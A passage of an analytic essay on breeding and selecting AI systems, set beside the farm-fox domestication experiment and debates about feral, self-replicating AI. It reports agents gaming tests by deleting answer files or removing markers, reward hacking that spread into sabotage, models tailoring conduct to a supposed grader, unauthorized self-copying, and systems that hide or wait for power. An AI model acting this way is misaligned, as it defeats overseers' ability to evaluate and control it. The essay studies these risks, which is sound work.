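Repeated measurement reduces the effect of luck, but halving the error takes four times as many test items. In the best-of-ten example, halving the error would cut the winner's measured lead from 2.2 to 1.7 units and raise its true lead from 1.1 to 1.4. The same number of test runs could cover forty candidates once each, and the winner's true lead would then be 1.5. So a quick, noisy test of many candidates can find a better one than a more precise test of fewer, even though the winner's score is less trustworthy. Similarly, GEPA could try about ten times as many programs with 16 selection items as with 256, and its held-out gains were about as large with 16.

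Testing more candidates raises the chance that one of them games the test. If one candidate in a hundred has a way to cheat, the chance of including at least one cheat is about 10% with ten candidates and 33% with forty. The cheat is likely to win, and repeating the same test would only confirm its high score.

An audit is a test that plays no part in selection. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of each system on 64 separate items. This took 128 test runs per system, a tenth as many as a system with 16 selection items used to test candidates. The audit removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. If selectors start discarding candidates that fail the audit, it becomes another selection test, and they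 need a new audit.

Fresh test items stop candidates from adapting to particular questions, but somebody has to write them. Selectors also have to retest the current version each round to make a fair comparison, which adds a quarter to the amount of testing when there are four candidates. Fresh items did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried them. They also don't remove a loophole that every version of the test shares. Ofria's programs got past a test with random inputs by misbehaving only some of the time. Catching intermittent misbehavior takes many observations of the same candidate, preferably in ordinary use, though selectors may then discover the problem only after it has done some harm.

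Requiring a minimum gain adds no work, but it discards small improvements and can cut off lines that get worse before they get better. It makes the most sense when most proposed changes are harmful and a mistake would be hard to undo. It does not protect against gaming, because candidates that cheat often make the largest gains. The agent that removed the markers had a perfect score, and so did the programs that benefited from the deleted answer files. Selectors should have someone examine any sudden jump in score before they copy the candidate responsible. This takes expert time and slows the rounds that seem to be going best.

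## Checking whether selected behaviour reflects selected values

A candidate can pass every test without deception and still behave badly later. It may have behaved well only because that was the easiest way to finish the tasks it had met so far. Selectors who audited it on similar tasks would find nothing wrong, but the good behavior could stop when the tasks change. If they are breeding for friendly conduct, they need to know whether the result will also be friendly in conditions they never tested. Animal breeders have tried something similar, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite breeding in their arguments.

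### The farm-fox experiment

Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. He believed that early farmers must have chosen animals mainly for tameness, and that the other typical features of domestic animals followed from that choice. The geneticist Lyudmila Trut later took over the work in Novosibirsk. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes its first forty years.

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Farmers had kept foxes since the start of the century, so these were already tamer than wild foxes. In the years before 1999, the breeders typically let only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females reproduce. They did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief, timed contact with people, so that any tameness would come from the genes.

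Testing began when a pup was a month old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could approach either the person or another pup. The experimenters repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old. They then put each fox in a class:

- Class III foxes fled from people or bit when handled.
- Class II foxes let people pet them but showed no friendliness.
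- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

Trut's team added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes had become friendlier than the scale allowed for. The elite then made up 2% of the selected foxes, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that they made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

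To separate inheritance from upbringing, the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between tame and aggressive females. About 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter was genetic. At that heritability, the breeder's equation predicts fast progress. The top 5% of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% of females about 1.40. Pups inherit equally from both parents, so the selection differential, S, is the average of the two, 1.73. The expected gain is 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If nothing else changed, the average fox would be three standard deviations tamer after five generations, while the tamest of 130 founders would have been only about 2.6 above average. The breeders would then need a new top class for tameness, and they did add one.

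The criterion clearly mattered. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes a second line of foxes that the researchers bred for aggression. More than a hundred genes differ in activity between the two lines in the brain's prefrontal cortex.

There is less evidence about how the tame foxes behaved outside the test. Several pups that researchers raised at home or in the laboratory became good-tempered pets and formed close bonds with people. Some foxes escaped from the farm for days, but all of them came back. Both observations suggest that the friendliness carried over. However, Trut thinks the escaped foxes probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have returned for food.

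The tame pups were friendly toward people, the trait the breeders had scored, but they were not gentle in general. When several met a handler together, they snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for attention. Similarly, a model bred for kindness to its users could be ruthless toward other AI systems or other people.

Breeding may also leave an animal's basic motives alone. According to the review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, domestication usually changes how readily an animal shows a behavior without altering the behavior itself. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of humans, the birds became calmer and more tolerant of each other but were still as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. If AI systems respond the same way, selection for polite conduct might make a system slower to act on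 an unwanted aim without removing the aim.

### The dispute over floppy ears

The first side effects of the selection were patches of white fur, which appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that did not meet properly. The tame foxes matured about a month earlier than others and had on average one more pup per litter. After 12 generations, their stress hormone levels were slightly more than half those of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations the levels had halved again.

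Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev proposed that the genes controlling hormones and the nervous system affect both an animal's behavior and the timing of its growth, so selecting on behavior also changes the body. For example, pups are born with floppy ears, and slower development could keep them floppy.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the 1880s. In 1928, a promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows a man holding one in his arms. Canadian farmers had also deliberately bred for white spots.

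Lord and colleagues attribute a trait to selection for tameness only if it appears or spreads rapidly when selection begins, is significantly more common in the selected population, and is more likely to occur in the tamer animals within that population. They found no trait in the foxes that met all three criteria.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | On Canadian farms earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
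| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The differences in spotting and tails are large, but sampling drift could have caused them. The foxes had passed through at least three bottlenecks, when a few animals founded the Canadian farms, then the Russian farms, then the experiment. The experimenters also knew which traits Belyaev expected. If they unconsciously gave better tameness scores to foxes with spots, they were selecting for spots directly.

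Other biologists thought this went too far. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (Wright and colleagues, 2020) argues that the three requirements are too strict and that a small core of shared traits remains. But it agrees that there is little evidence for pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, which would explain why the other traits come with tameness. *Straw Foxes* (Zeder, 2020) also objects to the evaluation. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait all domesticated animals share, and that they share it by definition.

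The dispute does not overturn the main result, that strict selection for tameness quickly produced much tamer foxes. Lord and colleagues accept that the differences in the foxes' social development are heritable. The lower stress hormones are also hard to separate from tameness. But the experiment does not establish that selecting for tameness causes spots or floppy ears, so people who cite those traits to warn about side effects in AI are relying on the weakest part of the evidence.

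AI developers could make the comparison that is missing for the foxes by checking, in several separate lineages, whether the more honest models within a generation are also the less tactful ones. If this pattern recurs across lineages, sampling drift is unlikely to explain it.

*Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* points out that the foxes' fast change in the first ten generations strongly suggests the founders already carried the relevant variation. Breeding made the foxes' existing friendliness much more common and much stronger. When Belyaev tried the experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

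### Christiano's breeding analogy

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He often compares AI training with natural selection, which favored humans who left more descendants but produced people who use contraceptives. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that animal breeding is a better comparison, mainly because people can deliberately shape AI training.

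Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, thinks that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) would quite likely have both traits, up to the highest abilities that humans have now. He thinks that if the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

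The first claim is about abilities we already know. Friendly and highly intelligent people exist, so breeders would have examples to select from and a fair idea of what to look for. The fox experiment gives this claim some support.

The second claim depends on gradual change. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI systems as their intelligence increases, so nobody would have to instill values in a weak system and hope those values survive a sudden jump in intelligence. Each generation of overseers would only need to judge candidates slightly more capable than themselves. The fox breeding experiment cannot test this, because the breeders did not select for intelligence and always remained far more capable than the animals.

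Christiano offers the analogy tentatively and mostly without argument, in an essay where Christiano also writes that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. The essay concedes that a capable system could behave well in training for a very wide range of motives, since doing so preserves its influence. It also concedes that there is probably no fixed reward that people would be happy to see an arbitrarily intelligent system pursue as hard as possible. Christiano is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the system. A breeding program with a fixed test would lack this safeguard. In Eicher's simulation, too, the best results required evaluators who kept improving.

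### Drives that only correlate with the criterion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the opposing view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that selection acts on behavior, so it keeps any internal drive that produced good behavior under the selection conditions, even if the drive only correlates with what the selectors wanted. When the system gets new options, it can satisfy the drive in ways unrelated to the criterion.

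An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids many poisons without knowing what poison is. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes this distaste as a proxy for natural selection, because it makes the animal reject dangerous food before the food can kill it. A taste for sugar and fat similarly led our ancestors to nourishing food. People later invented ice cream, which satisfies that taste better than anything in our ancestors' environment but can make people ill.

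Quintin Pope replies in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not select against a love of ice cream before ice cream existed. AI developers can put the equivalent of ice cream into training and penalize systems that choose it. This helps with temptations that developers can foresee and build, but Yudkowsky worries mostly about options that a system discovers for itself once it is more capable than its developers.

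Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares add that it is hard to stage the most important option, which is the chance to take over. An assistant that answers questions has few ways to get what it wants except by being helpful, while a system that could take over and develop its own technology would have many. An ordinary person told that he was now emperor of the galaxy would not believe it, and a capable AI system might not believe a staged test either. Testers could instead hand over real power in small steps, but a system with the wrong values would have good reason to behave well until it had more power, just as a disloyal general with one battalion would wait for the rest of the army. Dog breeders don't have this problem because dogs never have more options than their owners.

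They also object that breeders start from a creature they know. Dogs' bodies, instincts and social habits vary within fairly narrow limits, and people had seen thousands of generations of them. Even so, people who wanted flat-faced dogs got pugs that struggle to breathe. Nobody understands the inside of a language model nearly as well, so a model could change in many more ways without its selectors noticing. Selection ignores whatever the selector cannot see. Tigers have bright orange fur, but deer hardly distinguish orange from green, so the color does not give the tigers away. People who select AI systems may likewise miss traits that only matter later.

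This objection is stronger because the fox experiment began with animals that had already lived on farms for generations. But language models have a head start too, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone selects them for conduct. They can already imitate friendly people, along with many other kinds.

### How exact the values have to be

In an essay on the book written shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that current methods will probably produce systems with partly alien motives, and that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals could ruin the world if it pursued them hard enough. Carlsmith disagrees with the book about whether developers need to build such a system. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. Its motives would then concern its own actions more than the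 state of the world in the distant future.

Carlsmith argues that this goal leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, and people can construct pictures that fool them, but they are reliable enough for many practical purposes. Similarly, an AI system's aversion to seizing power would only have to work in the situations the system actually meets, rather than match human judgment in every conceivable case.

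Carlsmith distinguishes four reasons a system might not go rogue: it is satisfied with what it can get by cooperating, it dislikes the rogue action itself, it fears the consequences of failing, or it has little interest in power. All four produce the same good behavior in a weak system, so selectors who see only that behavior cannot tell which motive they are breeding. The motives have different effects when the system becomes stronger. Fear of failing no longer restrains a system that is sure to succeed, and satisfaction can disappear when a much better option comes along. A dislike of the action itself could survive both changes.

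Even a real dislike of particular actions may not be enough, because a system that also has long-term goals can look for a harmful action it doesn't dislike. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than humans. The hope is to use moderately capable systems to help make the next ones safe, and to move quickly to a better arrangement.

Heylighen rejects the comparison with evolved drives. He argues that living things want to survive because natural selection removed those that did not maintain themselves, while language models produce answers for other people and take their goals from the prompt, so they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This argument is weaker for systems that people breed than for ordinary chatbots, because repeatedly discarding some systems and copying others creates the condition that Heylighen says is missing.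 If a system's behavior affects whether people discard it, selection can favor behavior that protects it.

### Is training more precise than breeding?

Another argument, which circulated on AI forums in 2026, is that Christiano's analogy understates what AI training can do. Breeders have to wait for useful variation and can then only keep or reject the whole animal, while gradient training adjusts every parameter directly. Developers can also provide billions of examples of the behavior they want. Gradient training taught language models to speak English, which nobody could breed a dog to do.

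According to the argument, the two processes also differ in what they can represent. A dog's genes contain nothing like the idea of a good companion for humans, so breeders had to select for cruder traits such as calmness and attachment. Language models have an idea of honesty and can explain it in detail, and training might connect that idea to their behaviour. Carlsmith makes a similar point against comparing training with natural selection, which could not make humans care directly about genetic fitness because nobody had the concept until recently.

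Critics answer that although gradient training very precisely controls what a model does on the training examples, the dispute is about what it does on other inputs. Two models can give the same answer on every training example for different reasons. A model may also understand honesty perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what its graders will accept.

Many different systems would pass the same tests, but training is not equally likely to produce each of them, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit the data. The people who make this reply therefore go too far when they suggest, as they sometimes do, that the outcome is close to a lottery. Still, nobody has shown that the simplest pattern is the one the developers intended. If evaluators usually reward honest answers but also reward some convincing false ones, "say what the evaluator will approve" fits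 the data better than "be honest".

The precision of gradients matters less for directed selection than it may seem, because selectors choosing among finished models can only accept or reject each model as a whole, as a breeder does with animals, even if gradient training produced the models. Selectors could use gradients to teach good conduct, then reject the models in which that training did not carry over. This works only if the training did carry over in some models and the selectors' tests can identify them.

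### Evidence from language models

Training a model on one narrow behavior can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, and in some of them it recommended that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

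A breeder would call the hostility a correlated response to training on insecure code. The correlation may come from the human writing that models learn from, in which people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be malicious in other ways.

A comparison in the same study suggests that trainers can alter the correlation. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code without becoming hostile. Breeders can rarely do this. Their reason for breeding foxes for tameness, for example, does not affect whether the foxes develop spots.

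Cheating in training can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so selectors who tested it only by talking to it would have kept it.

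Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Advising someone else is quite different from being tempted oneself, so the training was more than practice for the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

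Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. A selection test alone therefore cannot establish whether a model's behaviour reflects the selected values, because two training methods can both raise the score while only one improves the model more widely.

The success is also not typical. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in a discussion of the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarizing the laboratory's experience and gave no failure rate, but a company has little reason to exaggerate this problem in its own models.

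Bad behavior may seem to spread more easily than good behavior partly because people judge the two by different standards. They call a model broadly misaligned if one answer in five is hostile, but would call it broadly good only if it behaved well almost every time.

### What would favor each side

Carlsmith complains that pessimists count every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy. If one is informative, so is the other. To avoid this uneven counting, both sides could say beforehand which results they would accept as evidence.

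| What researchers observe | Favors Christiano | Favors Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in settings unlike the selection tests | Stays good | Is good only in similar settings |
| Conduct as a system gains real options | Stays the same at each step | Gets worse as options increase |
| Successive, more capable generations | The same care keeps working | Each generation needs much more correction |
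| Conduct when a system's beliefs about its grader change | Hardly changes | Follows the grader's supposed wishes |

On the first row, Kutasov and colleagues have one result for each side, and Lindsey's experience favors the pessimists. The second row also favors them, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had found options that nobody meant to give them, though some agents refused. On the last row, the pessimists can point to the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted, though it had received no safety training. The third row matters most for Christiano's argument, and checking it requires a series of generations that developers trained and tested in comparable ways.

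Selectors learn most from tests on which the two explanations of a model's behaviour predict different results. Suppose a model with the intended values would pass an ordinary conversation test 99% of the time, and one with drives that only correlate with those values would pass 97% of the time. Each pass favours the intended values by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and 100 independent passes favour them by a factor of only 7.7. If a test that gives the model more options has pass rates of 99% and 60%, each pass favours the intended values by a factor of 1.65, and ten independent passes by about 150. If both kinds of model would always pass a test, repeated passes provide no evidence about which kind is being tested.

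A system that is waiting for a better opportunity would pass both tests. Good results from systems in weak positions therefore cannot fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, but bad results could support their argument much earlier. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by looking inside the models. Just as the Novosibirsk team bred aggressive foxes, selectors could breed a second line of systems for hostile conduct, which they would have to keep under tight security, and compare its internal workings with those of the friendly line. If a model from the friendly line began to resemble the hostile one whenever it seemed to be unobserved, selectors would have a warning before it did any harm.

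## Keeping reproduction under the selectors' control

Selectors who bred a hostile line of models for comparison would have to keep anyone from copying it out of the laboratory. Friendly lines need similar care because a criterion shapes a population only while the selectors decide which members reproduce. If systems can also spread some other way, whatever helps them do so becomes a second criterion that nobody chose.

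### How systems spread without the selectors

People can copy a model outside the breeding program. A thief can take its weights, a competitor can train a new model on its output, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and change them. AI systems may also copy themselves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites recent experiments in which AI systems did so without authorization.

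Copies that escape do not necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses multiply without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on. An AI agent that keeps a memory and rewrites its own instructions could produce new variants itself.

Users and platforms also select among the systems that developers release, so developers alone don't decide which ones spread. Suppose a laboratory releases two models that score 80 and 60 for honesty. Because the less honest model flatters them, users build nine versions of it for every one they build of the other. If each version keeps its parent's score, the average version scores 62.

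Competition among selectors is harder to notice, because each selector may still have full control of its own systems. Hendrycks argues that if a company has to pick whatever sells best, the market has largely set the company's criterion.

### The case for calling AI domesticated

Boudry and Friederich think people still guide AI evolution closely enough that selfishness is unlikely to result. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which places populations on several scales, such as how accurately members copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on a member's own traits rather than luck. Populations range from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clearly defined offspring.

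AI development also looks marginal on these scales, because lineages mix and designers can replace a whole system at once. Above all, people with some foresight guide both variation and selection. Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more, since breeders who wait for random variation still decide what to do with it.

They therefore call current AI systems domesticated. Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own become feral. AI systems are likewise feral if they came from directed selection but now reproduce without supervision.

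A domesticated system can still be dangerous. If an army bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible and controlled every copy, those systems would be fully domesticated. The argument is about selfishness caused by blind selection, and it does not address whether breeders will choose well.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is weaker on deception. A selfish system that understood the criterion could hide its selfishness. They reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that for deception to evolve, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Yet Ofria's self-copying programs had no selfish aims and still evolved to hide their speed from a test.

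### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the journal PNAS that the comparison with domestic animals gives false reassurance. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them one by one. PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's answer in July, with a reply.

One objection is that developers, unlike farmers, select for intelligence, which can weaken their control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. In Boudry's view, a desire to dominate must come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

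The chess example doesn't address much of the objection. Chess skill is useful only in chess, but developers now select agents for their skill at writing code and operating computers, which an agent would need to leave a test environment or copy itself. These skills can make a system harder to control even if it has no desire for power.

Müller and colleagues also see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding tests that largely decided which agents had offspring. He contrasts the machine with Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody selected among them. Parasites evolved in Tierra even though it was closed off from other computers. Boudry is right that people controlled reproduction in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that did not make the criterion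 a good one. One agent got a perfect honesty score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, selectors will have to judge them by outward behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Selectors would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million cases.

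Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but notes that until recently breeders always worked this way, because they knew nothing about genes. Breeders could usually survive their mistakes, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but their record is much less reassuring if one failure could affect the whole world.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that avoiding a technology can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. But both sides support the most direct measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

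### Containment that only partly works

Boudry and the three scientists also agree that imperfect containment selects for systems that can evade it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose a million feral AI copies are running, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. Every month, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and each survivor then makes one new copy. Hidden copies make up 5% of the population after one month, 71% after two and 99% after three. By then the population has fallen to about a thousand. It will not fall any further, because the hidden copies replace their losses every month, so defenders could mistake the early drop for success.

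Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have coped for decades with computer viruses that change their own code to avoid detection. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could track down the feral ones.

This gives some reassurance about extinction, but a species can survive a parasite that kills a large share of its members. Boudry points out that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Boudry also admits that humans drove several species of large animal to extinction, but answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders. The argument therefore depends on keeping the defending AI systems capable and under control.

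### Are many breeders safer than one?

Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify open models. Müller and colleagues say that with so many selectors, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication normally happened this way. Thousands of breeders shaped medieval crops and dog breeds in many directions, often without a plan. If AI breeders also want different things, their systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

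Whether many breeders are safer than one depends on the danger. A single breeder with a mistaken criterion would spread the mistake everywhere, while many breeders would probably make different mistakes. But if one escape could do lasting damage everywhere, each additional breeder makes that damage more likely. If 50 independent breeders each had a 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous system escape, the chance of at least one escape in a year would be 64%.

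Having many breeders does not guarantee variety either. *The sterile society* argues that modern technology intensifies selection on proxies, which makes strategies more alike. AI developers compete on many of the same benchmarks and often start from the same models. On Hugging Face, many separate developers made descendants of existing models, but these descendants tended to keep English and drop other languages. A hidden flaw in a popular parent model could also spread to models made by breeders with very different aims.

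Some breeders will also want harmful traits. Müller and colleagues expect platforms to select for engagement or evading filters, and attackers to select for the ability to attack. Boudry compares such systems to cigarettes that companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than to blind evolution.

That may be the correct cause, but it doesn't help a laboratory whose honest model now has thousands of flattering descendants. People deliberately made each one without anyone choosing the overall result. This is already open competition, even if no AI system has ever copied itself. Boudry's point about diversity is a good reason to have many criteria, but not to leave copying and release uncontrolled.

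### When stronger penalties backfire

Selectors could try to restore control by penalizing systems that behave badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models what happens when evaluators sometimes misjudge the systems they penalize. It compares four types:

- Self-directed systems put all their resources into their own replication.
- Compliant systems help people, which costs them 10% of their reproduction.
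- Display systems are self-directed but spend 15% on appearing helpful.
- Escape systems spend 20% on reproducing outside the channels that people control.

Evaluators wrongly penalize 10% of compliant systems and miss 10% of self-directed ones. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

| Reproduction lost to a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
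|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow fastest when the penalty is weaker than that. At a penalty of 90%, display systems grow fastest, because evaluators never catch them but still penalize some compliant systems by mistake.

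More accurate evaluation helps more than harsher penalties. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, compliant systems would keep their advantage even when the penalty was 100%. But if appearing helpful took less effort than being helpful, no penalty would favor compliance.

Boudry also describes newer AI models' better scores on alignment tests as "domestication working as advertised". In the model, however, average scores would also rise if display systems took over, so selectors need evidence from outside those tests to know which is happening.

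### What happens after control ends

Systems that escaped human control would start with the traits their breeders had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Friendliness might last in AI systems too if it didn't take resources away from reproduction, but helping people often does.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* estimates how quickly alignment would disappear if helping people reduced an aligned system's reproduction by 5% and people had stopped favoring the systems that help. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its earlier value in each human generation. A population that started 99% aligned would be 88% aligned after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

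The period of control affects how many systems of each type exist when it ends, but not which type grows fastest afterward. Selectors could remove every fully self-directed system before giving up control. But if selection no longer favored alignment, the least aligned of the remaining types would take over, and copying might eventually produce an even less aligned one.

Alignment can last if it continues to help AI lineages reproduce. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them, and people can choose which to restore. Suppose such failures happen in 5% of AI generations, copies that help people reproduce 10% less, and people restore only the copies that helped. If systems cannot restore themselves, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its copies help people. Selectors would need to set up such rewards before relaxing control,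 because otherwise aligned systems would become rarer in the meantime.

The rewards can also fail, because systems that can repair themselves have less reason to help. The rewards depend on people checking which systems deserve restoration, too. Anyone who leaves this work to others still shares the benefits, so in the model, people who avoid the work outcompete those who do it.

The model has a similar result about people who can manage without AI. The penalties that humans can impose depend on how many such people there are. If independence from AI reduces people's growth by 30% and AI fails in 6% of human generations, competition keeps only 20% of people independent. In one of the paper's examples, control requires 40%. If failures become rarer, fewer people stay independent, so more reliable AI can weaken human control.

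These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because the model assigns each lineage a fixed tendency to help and its systems do not plan ahead. More capable systems might change their behavior as soon as they noticed that control was ending, well before selection had changed the population.

### Why one careful selector may not be enough

Competition among developers does not always make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers care about safety and airlines compete to provide it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, investigations revealed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

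Regulation, liability and public preferences made safety profitable in these industries. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and its makers understand it less well. Buyers' incentives may differ too, since an airline passenger has a strong personal interest in a safe plane, while the buyer of a ruthless AI agent may profit from harm to others.

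*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores where competition could lead if nothing made good behavior profitable. In one scenario, uploads, which are digital copies of human minds, compete by buying more and more of their thinking from specialized programs, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, minds remain conscious, but those that never stop working displace those that make time for friendship, art or play.

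Bostrom asks how people could prevent these outcomes if they were the default, though he does not predict either one. One option is to stop dangerous variants from appearing. Encryption and error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate random copying errors. But minds would still change as they learned and combined with one another, and preventing that might require a static society in which nobody could experiment. Some people would also want, from the start, to make as many copies of themselves as possible.

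Bostrom therefore prefers to change which kinds of systems succeed. A government could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidize minds that lead worthwhile lives. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most useful, whereas a ban would lose its benefits. The tax would only have to stop systems without worthwhile lives from taking over the resources that worthwhile lives depend on. It would not have to eliminate these systems, because many of them would be harmless or useful.

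A single country with competitors could not maintain the tax. The tax would make its economy less productive, so countries without the tax would gradually overtake it, and selection would act on countries instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might abandon the tax before its economy fell behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run.

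### Could several selectors agree?

Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, writes that a singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that includes provisions for its own enforcement. Several selectors could therefore be enough if they acted as one on the rules that mattered. Bostrom also notes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Who could legitimately hold such power is a separate question.

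How long an agreement could last depends on how much computing power its members lose by following it. Suppose they control 99% of the world's AI computing power, and the rules leave them with 5% less each year than they would otherwise have had. If outsiders face no such loss and nobody interferes with them, they catch up in about 90 years. If members lose 20% a year, outsiders catch up in about 21 years, which could include a very large number of AI generations.

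Members could change this by penalizing outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chips. If this slowed outsiders' growth each year more than the rules slowed members' growth, the outsiders would fall further behind. The alliance would then be changing what succeeds, as Bostrom recommends. It would also have to detect members who cheated, and it could pay inspectors so that nobody had to check for free.

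The members could share rules about copying, testing and release while each kept its own values and selection criterion. This would preserve much of the variety that Boudry values and reduce the chance that one careless breeder exposed everyone to an escape. Bostrom also thinks a singleton could be quite minimal and leave room for experiments, provided it could step in if one went badly.

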